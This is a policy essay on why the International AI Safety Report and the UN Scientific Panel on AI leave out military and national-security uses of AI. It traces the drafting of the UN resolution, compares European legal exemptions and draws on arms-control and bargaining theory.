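# Why International Scientific Assessments of AI Leave Out Military and National-Security Uses

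## What these assessments are and what they leave out

An international scientific assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) is a report in which appointed experts bring together existing research for governments, without telling them what to do. Two assessments try to cover AI for the whole world. One is the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), which governments commissioned at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The other comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), a group of 40 experts that the United Nations General Assembly established in August 2025. Both describe what AI systems can do and what harm they may cause, but mostly leave out how armed forces and intelligence services use them.

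The gap matters because the two countries that lead in AI are also military rivals. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) puts the United States' share of the computing power in the top 500 AI supercomputers at 75% and China's at 15%. Officials in either country will learn almost nothing from these assessments about how the other's military uses AI.

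### Who commissions them and who writes them

The usual model for such assessments is climate science. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which proposes that a leading AI conference do similar work, describes how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) operates. The United Nations set up the IPCC in 1988, and in 37 years it has produced six large reports, each with a summary for policymakers. Its mandate also asked for possible response strategies and elements of a future climate convention. The AI bodies have a narrower mandate. They survey ways to manage risk but say they do not make policy recommendations.

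Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the Safety Report. A team of more than 30 writers produced the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), with a secretariat from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, the research institute Bengio founded in Montreal. Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel, to which over 30 countries and international organisations nominate members (the 2026 list names China but not the United States). These nominees give technical feedback on a draft, as do senior researchers, civil society groups and companies that build the systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers then decide what to do with the comments, so a government can object to a sentence but cannot remove it.

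The UN Panel has a more formal charter. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, calls for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, with shorter thematic briefs as the Panel sees fit. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General ran an open call and recommended 40 members, no more than two from any one country, whom the Assembly appointed for three years. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, the call drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. Members serve in a personal capacity and represent no government, though they include two Americans, two Chinese and a Russian. In March 2026 they elected Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. UN staff support the work but do not direct the science, and the United Nations neither reviews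 nor approves the findings.

Governments therefore have most of their influence over the UN Panel before the experts start writing. They wrote its terms, appointed its members, and may reconsider the terms in a review that the Assembly plans for 2027. They also hear updates up to twice a year. The one dependable safeguard for a state worried about what independent scientists might write on a subject is to keep that subject out of the mandate. Neither the Panel nor the Safety Report covers military use, though the Safety Report's scope is set less formally. After consultation, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition themselves, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly so that their work would complement the Panel's.

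According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the *Preliminary Report*'s launch on 1 July 2026, Bengio argued that the experts should stay out of policy because recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and damage its ability to present evidence. He pointed to the political wrangling over the IPCC's executive summary. The Assembly created a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where states can debate what to do.

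### They read research and do not inspect systems

Both bodies work from what others have published. The General Assembly asked the UN Panel to synthesise and analyse existing research, but gave it no right to enter a laboratory, question an official or demand data. Bengio and colleagues drew on evidence published before December 2025. For example, their report that an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software comes from a competition that somebody else ran.

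These assessments cannot cover what nobody publishes. Ressa complained at the launch that companies can see how their AI systems behave in the real world, while everyone else sees only what the companies choose to share. The problem is presumably worse with a defence ministry, which has no customers to reassure and can prosecute staff who disclose information.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of AI rules in twenty places, also leaves out defence and national security, partly because governments often regulate AI in those fields through unpublished instruments. A researcher who finds no rule in the public record cannot tell whether the rule is secret or does not exist. Scientists looking for evidence about military AI would face the same problem, so they would still lack the facts even if scientific assessments were allowed to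 cover the subject.

### General-purpose and narrow, military and national-security

Four terms recur in what follows, and people often run them together.

*General-purpose AI* means models and systems that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide variety of tasks. *Narrow AI* means AI built for one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. A language model that summarises intercepted messages for an intelligence service is general-purpose, because the same model could summarise medical papers. A missile guidance system that only recognises one class of target is narrow. The Safety Report covers only general-purpose AI, so it would leave out the guidance system even if military secrecy were not an issue. The UN Panel focuses mainly on general-purpose systems but also discusses narrow ones.

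The line is less sharp than these examples suggest. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to other tasks. Their list of general-purpose systems also includes robotics and navigation. If an engineer adapted one of those robot models to steer a missile, it would be hard to say whether the result was still general-purpose.

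*Military use* is use by armed forces. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public opinion in nine countries, defines "military AI" as any AI-enabled system or capability developed for or deployed by the military. Weapons that select and kill without human control are an edge case under this definition. A guidance system counts as military AI, and so would a program that orders an army's spare parts.

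*National-security use* is wider than military use because it includes intelligence services and other security agencies as well as the armed forces. If a civilian agency uses a language model to summarise intercepts, the use concerns national security but is not plainly military. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems that companies put on the market exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so it does not cover a model sold only to that agency for that work. The UN resolution limits the Panel to "the non-military domain" but does not define the phrase, so it is unclear whether the agency's model falls within that domain.

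Some AI capabilities are *dual-use*, meaning they serve both civilian and military ends. The standard example is finding software vulnerabilities, which a company does to repair them and an intelligence service may do to break in. Scope rules based on who uses a system, and for what, do not exclude such capabilities from an assessment. In the Safety Report's section on cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues note that attackers associated with states already use general-purpose AI. The UN Panel discusses whether AI could help non-state actors make biological weapons, but treats the same technologies as outside its mandate to the extent that they concern the military domain. Readers can therefore learn something about what an army *could* do with AI from these discussions, but not what armies actually do with it.

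### Two claims about the omission

Whether the omission is wise depends on two claims:

The participation claim is that rival states take part in these assessments because the assessments leave out military and national-security uses, and would stay away if the experts included them. The information claim is that the experts leave out what rival states most need to know about each other.

These two views are compatible. Suppose that competing shipping firms agree to an annual survey of their trade. An outside accountant collects figures on accidents, wages and fuel, but by agreement never asks what prices the firms quote to customers. The firms join because the survey leaves out prices, yet each would very much like to know the others' prices. Both are true because prices are what each firm most wants to learn from its rivals and least wants to reveal. The problem is worse between states,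 because information that reassures a rival may also help it to attack or compete. This difficulty is known as the transparency-security trade-off.

Either claim can also fail, and each can fail in more than one way.

The participation claim holds only if some state takes part when military use is left out but would stay away if it were included. A state that would attend in both cases, or stay away in both, counts against the claim. Ressa said at the launch that the UN Panel's *Preliminary Report* is "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it prescribes no policy. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai similarly described the report as independent, scientific and non-politicised. Both comments are about the Panel's refusal to give advice. They make it plausible that rival states care about the limits on what experts may write, but they do not show whether a chapter on armed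 forces would drive any state away.

The information claim has its own weakness. Even if what rivals most lack is facts about each other's military AI, the claim assumes that an assessment covering the subject would have supplied some of those facts. If everything that matters is *private information*, which a state knows about its own capabilities or intentions and its rival does not, scientists who read published work could never have supplied it, and the omission does little harm. The omission also does little harm if rivals already learn what they need from spies, satellites and published budgets.

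Some of what a state needs to know about military AI, however, concerns the technology itself rather than a particular enemy's secrets. Examples include how often a type of target-recognition system mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, and whether language models push a crisis towards war when officers consult them. The answers may hold for every army that uses the technology. Researchers can study these questions in the open, and an assessment could report the findings without exposing anyone's arsenal. How much the omission matters depends a good deal on how much of the information rivals need is of this general kind.

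If both claims hold, governments face a tradeoff between participation and content. If only the participation claim holds, the omission is worthwhile, because it brings states in without losing useful information. If only the information claim holds, the omission is a mistake, because states gave up useful information without increasing participation.

The strongest support for the participation claim would be a state that joins a civilian body but refuses a similar one that covers military AI, or a delegation that says during drafting that it will accept the text only with the exclusion. The General Assembly's adoption of resolution 79/325 without a vote against it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the text already contained the exclusion and nobody knows how states would have treated a text without it. Comparisons between bodies also need care, since bodies differ in their sponsors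 and powers as well as their scope, and governments change between votes. Evidence for the information claim would be a documented military or intelligence use that would alter a rival's judgement and that the rival could not have worked out from civilian findings or learned elsewhere. An earlier assessment that covered a secret military subject but told governments nothing they could use would count against that claim.

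Founding texts can show what the drafters excluded and the reasons they gave in public. Theory can identify the conditions under which a narrower scope should bring rival states in. Votes and membership lists record what states then did, but seldom why. Earlier assessments of other subjects show whether experts have managed to work around military secrecy. Experiments and reports of actual use reveal what the civilian findings miss, and records of other channels, such as direct talks between armed forces, indicate whether rivals can learn it another way.

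## What the founding texts exclude, and the reasons they give

### The Safety Report's exclusion

The Safety Report began as an interim edition in May 2024, six months after the Bletchley Park summit. That edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), covers only general-purpose AI. It leaves out narrow AI, which companies use in medicine, advertising and banking, where it can do harm, and which armies also use. Its military example is lethal autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without a human decision, though it notes that these are "a very small subset" of military AI. The report states that such topics "are covered in other fora and are outside the scope" of the edition.

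The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, January 2025) repeats the exclusion with small changes to the surrounding text. It drops the earlier remark that autonomous weapons are a small part of military AI, and the explanation that a short deadline had led the writers to concentrate on general-purpose AI. The only reasons it now gives for that focus are the speed of progress in general-purpose AI and how little researchers know about its risks. A new sentence leaves the scope of later reports undecided.

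That leaves two stated reasons for omitting armed forces: their AI is narrow, and other forums deal with it.

The first reason covers less than it appears to. "Such topics" could mean autonomous weapons, military uses of narrow AI, or narrow AI in general, but the sentence doesn't exclude an army's use of a general-purpose model under any of these readings.

A general-purpose model remains general-purpose when an army adapts it to one job. In the 2025 edition, Bengio counts a model, and any system built on it, as general-purpose even if someone has adapted the model mainly for a narrower set of tasks. Adapting a model can mean training it further on a smaller set of data (fine-tuning), giving it particular instructions (prompting), or connecting it to other software.

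Suppose an army licenses a leading language model, fine-tunes it on old intelligence reports, connects it to a database of satellite images, and uses it only to suggest targets to officers. Both the model and the targeting system built on it are still general-purpose under the definition, because the model could perform many tasks before the army adapted it. A program that engineers wrote from scratch to recognise tanks would not qualify. The interim edition leads to the same result, because it counts even a system built on a specialised model, provided that model derives from a general-purpose one.

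The report focuses on models at least as capable as the most advanced of the day, such as GPT-4o. A good deal of military software presumably runs on older or smaller models, but the restriction depends on how capable a model is, not on who uses it, so the army in the example would still be covered. The report's findings about faults in models also apply to military uses, since a language model that invents facts for lawyers will also invent them for staff officers. However, the report does not cover where armies have installed such models or what happened when they failed there. The 2025 edition has chapters on fake content, cyber offence, biological attacks and the labour market, but none on armed forces.

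The second reason, that other forums cover the subject, is partly true. States had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for years when Bengio's team wrote its sentence. But if those weapons are a very small subset of military AI, as the interim edition says, those talks leave most of the subject untouched. Broader UN work came later. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the Secretary-General has since published his first report on military AI, and the General Assembly has agreed to hold informal exchanges on it in 2026. SIPRI finds that many such discussions are still exploratory, settling terms and listing concerns. When the team wrote its sentence, nobody had asked a panel of scientists to assess the evidence on military AI for all governments, as the Safety Report does for civilian uses.

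Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) open the second edition with a statement of scope that contains no military exclusion. They define general-purpose AI much as before and note that people often adapt it to particular fields. They then limit themselves to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. Military use of the newest models would seem to qualify, but again there is no chapter on it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues also do not list armed forces among the subjects they have dropped since 2025, presumably because the earlier edition had not covered them either.

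The writers leave broader questions to bodies such as the UN Panel, but the Panel's mandate excludes military AI.

### How the UN clause changed between drafts

The phrase "non-military domain" is older than the UN Panel. The General Assembly used it in March 2024 in resolution 78/265, its first general resolution on AI, which the United States had proposed. Six months later, states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that they also limited to the non-military domain. They decided in the Compact to create the Panel and the Global Dialogue.

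Costa Rica and Spain then led negotiations on the terms under which both bodies would work. According to *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, the two countries issued an outline on 28 February 2025, a first draft on 19 March, and four revisions between 15 May and 17 July. The military clause changed twice in substance over the last three revisions.

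Revision 2 of the draft for the UN General Assembly, dated 4 June, describes the Compact as containing commitments "to be undertaken in the non-military domain". It then asks the Panel to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, without setting any limit of its own. The draft leaves unclear whether the Panel could write about armed forces. The restriction could be read as applying only to the Compact, or as also binding the Panel because the Compact created it.

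Revision 3, of 24 June, moves the limit to the resolution itself. Under this wording, the UN General Assembly would have declared that its text "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes". This would neither have required the Panel to study military AI nor forbidden it to do so.

Revision 4 of the draft UN General Assembly resolution, dated 17 July, now applied the limit to the resolution "as well as the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue". The Assembly adopted this wording almost unchanged on 26 August. In about six weeks, language that had described an older agreement became a restriction on what the Panel's forty scientists may work on.

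The drafts do not show which delegation proposed which words. CADE reports that states quarrelled over a plan for a further General Assembly resolution on AI governance, but it does not mention a quarrel over the military clause or name a state that asked for it. Most likely, one or more delegations pressed for tighter wording and nobody cared enough to resist. Costa Rica and Spain could also have tightened it themselves to head off an objection they expected. Both explanations are guesses from the sequence of texts, which does not point to the United States, China or any other particular country.

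Other provisions that changed over the same weeks offer a little more evidence. Revision 3 required candidates for the Panel to disclose conflicts of interest, which revision 2 had only encouraged. It also had the Panel report to the Assembly up to twice a year instead of once. States were tightening their control over the Panel in several ways, so the military clause may have been part of a general caution about the new body rather than a response to particular alarm about defence.

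The plans for following up the Dialogue also changed. Revision 2 proposed a chapter in a later review of the Compact. Revision 3 replaced this with the separate resolution that caused the quarrel, revision 4 with a declaration that governments would negotiate, and the adopted text with consultations led by the Dialogue's co-chairs. The military limit first became stricter in the same draft that gave the process more political weight, which is consistent with states wanting protection before they accepted a more ambitious process. But the limit stayed when the plans were scaled back, and nobody seems to have given it up in exchange for something else.

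### What the adopted clause covers

A General Assembly resolution begins with a preamble, which recalls earlier decisions and sets out considerations, followed by numbered paragraphs that contain what the Assembly decides. The military clause is in the preamble, in a sentence that recalls the Compact. In the numbered paragraph that gives the Panel its task, the Assembly asks for assessments of the "opportunities, risks and impacts of artificial intelligence" and does not restrict the subject.

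A lawyer could argue that the restriction isn't binding because it appears in the preamble, which ordinarily guides how people read a resolution and does not itself give instructions. The argument would probably fail, because the Assembly wrote that the Panel's activities "are limited", which is hard to read as background, and the Panel treats the clause as binding. The clause's position may matter more in the future. States could lift the restriction by leaving one phrase out of the next preamble, without changing any numbered paragraph.

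The clause refers to military purposes and does not mention intelligence services, police or border guards. If the test is which institution uses a system, the result depends on how each country organises its government. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, is part of the defence department, while its British counterpart, GCHQ, answers to the Foreign Secretary. The same language model summarising the same kind of intercept would therefore count as military at the NSA and civilian at GCHQ. If the test is what the system is for, the result depends on whether the summary goes to a general or a trade negotiator, which an outside scientist is unlikely to know.

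A third difficulty is that civilian uses can have military consequences. SIPRI (2025) reports that the open release of highly capable general-purpose models could affect how countries compete in developing military technology, though experts disagree about the likelihood and severity of many such risks. The Panel may study the release itself, which is a commercial decision about a civilian product, but on a strict reading it may not study a resulting arms race, because that is a military matter. The Panel's first report discusses open models at some length, including their benefits for farming and medicine in poorer countries and their use by criminals to write malicious software, but it does not cover military competition.

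### How the UN Panel applies it

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 groups its findings under seven headings, one of which covers security. It does not address military applications or lethal autonomous weapons, and it cites the clause as the reason in a short passage near the end on the scope of the mandate.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reads the resolution's exclusion clause as covering military misuse of chemistry and biology, although the resolution mentions neither. It therefore lists only misuse by "non-State actors" among the subjects on which the evidence is too weak for firm conclusions. The Panel draws the line by who the attacker is because the technology provides no basis for one. The scientific question is how far AI lowers the expertise needed to make a dangerous chemical or biological agent, and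 much of the answer would apply equally to a terrorist group and to a small state's weapons programme. The experts can hardly study the first without learning something about the second.

The same choice shapes the discussion of security. The experts describe risks to critical infrastructure and civilian systems, and the help that advanced models might give private actors, but the security chapter does not cover what one government might do to another with the same tools. The Panel treats rivalry between states as a background condition. It warns of a race to the bottom between countries as well as companies, and elsewhere expects national-security considerations to restrict access to the most powerful models.

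The Panel does treat governments as a source of harm in its chapter on human rights. It writes that AI lets governments and businesses monitor whole populations, and cites a study of 37 countries in which language models rated states with tighter control of the media more favourably. An intelligence service or police force may well be doing the monitoring, so the experts have evidently not read "non-military" to mean "nothing to do with state security". But they discuss how surveillance affects people's privacy and freedom, whereas a rival government would want to know what the same service can discover about its own ministers and missile sites.

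The Panel is more open than the 2026 Safety Report about why it says little on some subjects. It lists seven subjects on which the evidence is weak and discusses its mandate separately. Readers can therefore tell that its mandate excludes military AI, while it says little about AI's effect on jobs because economists disagree.

The Panel plans short briefs on particular subjects and mentions the use of AI in space as a possible topic. This would be a more difficult case, because armed forces and civilian agencies often rely on the same satellites, and the Panel would have to decide repeatedly which uses a brief could mention. The Panel also says that it is ready to take on new tasks if member states set them, but it does not ask for a wider mandate.

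### Exemptions in European law

The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, also has a military exemption but defines it differently. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor does the work. If a company sells the same system to hospitals and to an army, the Act still applies to it as a civilian product.

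The Council of Europe, a 46-member organisation best known for its human-rights court, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence entirely. It also lets states choose not to apply the convention to activities that protect their national-security interests, on the understanding that they still respect international law and their own democratic institutions.

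| Text | Armed forces | Intelligence services | Police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, January 2025 | Outside if the AI is narrow; no express exclusion of general-purpose AI | Not mentioned in the scope clause | Not mentioned in the scope clause |
| UN resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Outside | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Outside if the purpose is exclusively military or defence | Outside if the purpose is exclusively national security | Inside |
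| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Outside | Each state may exempt activities that protect national security | Inside |

Both European texts name national security. The UN clause is narrower, although its drafters had these texts as recent models for a wider exclusion. They may have thought "non-military" was enough, or a wider phrase might have reopened an argument about state surveillance that some delegations wanted the Panel to take up. The drafts support neither explanation over the other.

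The European lawmakers also explained their reasons more fully. The AI Act's preamble says that national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state under the EU treaties, and that public international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The second reason resembles the Safety Report's remark about other forums, but the preamble names the alternative. The Council of Europe's reason is that its founding statute of 1949 puts national defence outside its work.

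The reasons for these legal exemptions do not carry over easily to scientific assessments. The AI Act and the convention create duties, so a government that accepted them for its armed forces might have to open a weapons programme to a regulator or defend it before a judge. An assessment creates no duties, so a government can consistently refuse to let a market regulator examine its missiles and still accept scientists summarising journal articles on missile guidance. The exemptions show that states routinely keep military matters out of general agreements on AI, but not that an assessment needs the same exemption.

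### Which reasons are on record

The Safety Report leaves out military uses on the grounds that they involve narrow AI and that other forums address them. The first reason does not apply to the general-purpose systems that armies adapt, and the other forums covered only part of the subject. The General Assembly excluded military uses from the UN Panel's scope without giving a reason.

Both omissions may have a practical reason, since the experts depend on published research and armed forces publish little. In the 2025 edition, Bengio writes that a good source, among other things, describes its methods clearly, discusses their limitations and has influenced other scientists. A secret evaluation of a targeting system could meet the first two criteria but probably not the third, and readers could not check any of them. Even commercial secrecy caused problems for that edition. Shortly before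 publication, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3. Bengio added a note about the scores but had to acknowledge that no public information existed about the model's real-world performance.

Nobody involved seems to have given this dependence as the reason for leaving out armed forces, so the connection is an inference. The dependence is also at most a partial explanation, because both bodies normally acknowledge when evidence is thin. Bengio's team promised to identify gaps in the literature in the hope of encouraging research, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists seven areas where evidence is weak. If secrecy were the whole explanation, one would expect a short chapter on military AI with a long list of unknowns, but there is no such chapter. Some public evidence is also available, since institutes such as SIPRI publish research on military AI.

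The political reason is that governments must agree to these assessments and would not agree to one that examined their armed forces. Parts of this are on record. States negotiated the UN clause line by line and made it stricter. For the Safety Report, Bengio thanks the nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel, who at the time included an official of the US Department of Commerce and a scientist from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, for "initially shaping the report's scope". He also reports that the British government agreed to the writers' complete independence, and the writers claim full discretion over the content. These statements are compatible if the nominees first helped to set the scope and the writers then decided what to say within it.

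The decisive evidence is missing from the record. Bengio does not say what the nominees asked for. They may have insisted on leaving out military uses, or the writers may have proposed it and met no objection. The published UN drafts do not show whether any state threatened to oppose the resolution unless it included the clause. It is plausible that states would have refused a wider mandate, but this is an inference from their general habits with military secrets, and the founding texts do not confirm it.

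Another explanation, often overlooked in writing about great-power rivalry, is that science and technology ministries ran the Safety Report. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published it, and the national nominees of 2025 came from universities, companies, research agencies and civilian ministries such as Türkiye's Ministry of Industry and Technology. None was listed as coming from a defence ministry. An official from an innovation agency usually has neither the clearance nor the authority to discuss what the army is doing, and so would avoid the subject even without considering what a rival might learn.

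If this is what happened, the participation claim has less support. Governments would have omitted military AI because they had sent civilian officials to discuss civilian subjects, and a report that also covered military AI might have needed different nominees without losing any countries. This explanation fits the UN resolution less well, because diplomats who spoke for their whole governments negotiated that text and tightened the military clause twice.

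## What theory predicts about a narrower scope

The founding texts do not show whether any state would have refused a wider mandate. Political scientists have studied the more general question of when rival governments share information and when they hide it for decades. Their arguments mostly concern trade, war and arms control, so they need some adapting to apply to a panel of scientists who read journal articles.

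### Why rivals join bodies that supply information

Governments keep setting up international institutions, even though most of these institutions cannot force them to do anything. Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) explains this largely by the information that institutions supply. Governments often miss deals that would benefit them all because each suspects that the others know something it does not. Keohane compared this to the used-car market, where buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one offer low prices, owners of good cars refuse to sell, and sales that both sides wanted never happen. Institutions reduce the suspicion through common standards, regular reports and frequent meetings between officials, which can make them worth joining even if they have no power to enforce agreements.

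*The demand for international regimes* (1982) argues that regimes (sets of rules and habits that govern one field) create demand for their own continuation if they provide high-quality information. They can therefore outlast the conditions that produced them.

The Safety Report and the UN Panel do little except supply information, so the theory fits them better than it fits most institutions. If the theory is right, leaving out military AI gives states less reason to take part, because they gain less from the report. A founder might still accept the omission, because a body that did its civilian work well could create demand for a wider mandate later.

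But Keohane wrote mainly about economic regimes, such as the one through which oil-importing countries cooperated from 1974 to 1981, and military information is more dangerous to share than economic information. A government that learns the true size of its partner's oil stocks can negotiate a better deal, but that knowledge seldom enables it to invade.

### Why states conceal their strength

Two governments that both knew how a war would end could agree on that result in advance and save lives and money. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why they so often fail to. Suppose two states dispute something worth $100, and war would cost each of them $20. If both think the odds are even, fighting is worth $30 to each, and both would prefer any split that gave each more than $30. If each is certain it would win, fighting seems worth $80 to each, and no split of $100 can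 give both that much.

Fully rational leaders could disagree in this way only if they had different information, and in principle both would gain by sharing it. Fearon argues that they don't because they have reasons to mislead each other. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide it so that a rival can't prepare a defence or spoil a surprise attack.

In a simple model of a territorial dispute, talk alone does not change the risk of war. State A decides how much of the territory to take, and state B then accepts the loss or fights. Before A decides, B may announce which interests it would fight for. If B loses nothing by making an announcement, it will always make whichever one leads A to take least, whatever it really intends. A knows this and ignores the announcement. An announcement carries information only if B must give something up to make it, as when a state builds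 weapons, mobilises troops or signs an alliance.

Fearon cites the historian Ian Nish on a possible case of successful concealment. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians thought little of the Japanese army, perhaps because it was deliberately secretive. The British, who had recently become Japan's allies, had a better idea of the army's strength.

It is less certain how far the model's exact results apply to other kinds of bargaining. *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay 2009) notes that researchers typically do not know whether such findings would hold if the rules of the game changed, and it looks for results that hold across a broad class of games. The basic point about costless statements needs little mathematics, however, and it matters for any assessment of military AI. If a defence ministry tells a panel that its targeting software rarely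 makes mistakes, rivals should learn almost nothing when the panel repeats the claim. They would learn more from experiments that the ministry did not control.

Fearon also notes that military analysts with the same facts may reach different conclusions because war and technology are complicated. He calls this entirely plausible but leaves it out of his theory because perfectly rational analysts would not disagree in this way. A scientific assessment is much better suited to addressing such disagreements than to uncovering secrets. If two general staffs disagree about whether language models recommend escalation in a crisis, a panel could tell them which published experiments were sound.

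Two states that know each other's strength exactly may still fight, because neither trusts the other to keep a bargain once one of them has pulled ahead. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this reasoning to a race towards AI far more capable than people, and concludes that such commitment problems add more to the risk of a pre-emptive war than private information does. The argument is theoretical, and the essay measures neither effect. If it is right, facts about a rival's military AI are not what states most need, which weakens the information claim.

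### The transparency-security trade-off

Governments could inspect each other instead of relying on unreliable announcements, but they seldom allow it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*.

In their model, one state could arm in secret and another watches it. They can agree that the first will not arm and that the second will make concessions in return. The agreement survives only if cheating does not pay:

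δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the expected profit from cheating. A secret attempt to arm costs k and succeeds in any one period with probability λ, and G is what the state gains from success compared with being caught and punished. The left side is the expected punishment. S is how much more the two states get in total with the agreement than without it, which is the most the watching state can offer as a reward and later withdraw. Cheating comes to light if the attempt succeeds and the new weapons become known. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, monitoring detects it with probability τ. The factor δ, which is below one, is the weight states give to the next period compared with the present one.

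If spies and satellites make τ high enough, the states can do without inspections. Otherwise, the state that might arm has to open its bases and factories. Doing so raises τ, but the rival may also learn how to attack more effectively. An agreement therefore requires τ to be between a minimum, below which one state cannot trust the agreement, and a maximum, above which the watching state would do better to exploit what it has learned. When the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible, although both states would gain from one. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only compliance, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Their online appendix extends the main results to cases where both rivals can arm.

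Iraq is their starkest case. It had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, and could have avoided invasion in 2003 by proving it. But the office that had concealed those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Letting inspectors question that office would have shown that the weapons were gone, but might also have shown his enemies how to reach him.

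Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Anyone could see a battleship under construction, so the naval treaties needed no inspections. Limits on aircraft would have required inspections because a factory could switch from making airliners to making bombers. In 1932 the British Admiralty objected that inspectors might find British stocks of war material dangerously low, and a minister feared that France would then stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it.

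The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows that negotiators can soften the trade-off. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. Negotiators later settled on access to a single production site, with a sensor that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

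Coe and Vaynman chose these cases themselves, and each has other possible explanations, but some of the documents strongly support theirs. A 1951 CIA report said outright that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviets less room for concealment but put more American secrets at risk. Domestic politics also affects what rivals will accept. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

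The nearest parallel to a civilian-only assessment is the nuclear deal with Iran. It provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases, even though Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb at some of them. Coe and Vaynman defend the omission because inspectors at the bases could have identified targets for a future attack, so Iran might have refused the whole deal. The participation claim is the same argument applied to AI.

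The parallel with arms inspections is weak, because an assessment based on published papers exposes far less than a team of inspectors does. But states also have less reason to tolerate exposure, since they have made no promise to disarm that others would need to verify. It is hard to tell from theory alone which difference matters more.

In a note, Coe and Vaynman assume that a state has already published any information whose disclosure would help it, so monitoring can add only what the state preferred to withhold. If that is roughly true of military AI, a panel that used only public information would not alarm the state much or reveal much to its rival.

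A narrower scope would still leave two ways for sensitive information to be exposed. Experts can combine harmless facts into a harmful one, for example by comparing a procurement notice with a conference paper and a job advertisement. Officials who comment on a draft may also give something away, since correcting one figure and ignoring the next reveals something about both. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar danger in voluntary reports, from which a rival may infer what the state left out.

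### Telling military AI from civilian AI

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe that nearly every technology has both civilian and military uses, yet states have managed to limit some and failed to limit others. They explain the difference with two variables.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on physical appearance, whether military and civilian versions develop along the same path, how their owners deploy them, and how fast one can become the other. When the two are hard to tell apart, a state needs closer monitoring to catch cheating. *Integration* is how widely a technology has spread through the armed forces and the civilian economy. Monitoring a highly integrated technology reveals more, because an inspector who examines one use also learns about others.

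| | Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with a mix of checks | Nuclear technology: an agreement with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Ships: agreements that rely on each side's own intelligence | Cyber weapons, and drones since 2006: proposals but no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner of this table the "dead zone", because states there need close monitoring but cannot accept it. They examined 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, for a total of 29 episodes. They judge that 23 episodes strongly support their theory, one moderately supports it, and five are neutral. They scored the episodes themselves, and only five episodes fall in the dead zone, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact tally.

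Military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and warheads on the same boosters from similar pads. By the early 1970s the military had put its missiles in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and stayed above ground. American analysts could now tell them apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. Satellites, however, became harder to distinguish from weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and attempts to ban anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989.

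General-purpose AI scores low on distinguishability by all four tests. The file that contains a language model looks the same on an army's computer as on a bank's. Military and civilian versions come from the same expensive training, and an engineer can convert one into the other by fine-tuning it or rewriting its instructions, perhaps in days. Deployment differs somewhat, since armies run some software on closed networks, but outsiders cannot see those networks. Integration is high because the same model can write code, translate intercepts and plan deliveries, and another copy costs almost nothing to make.

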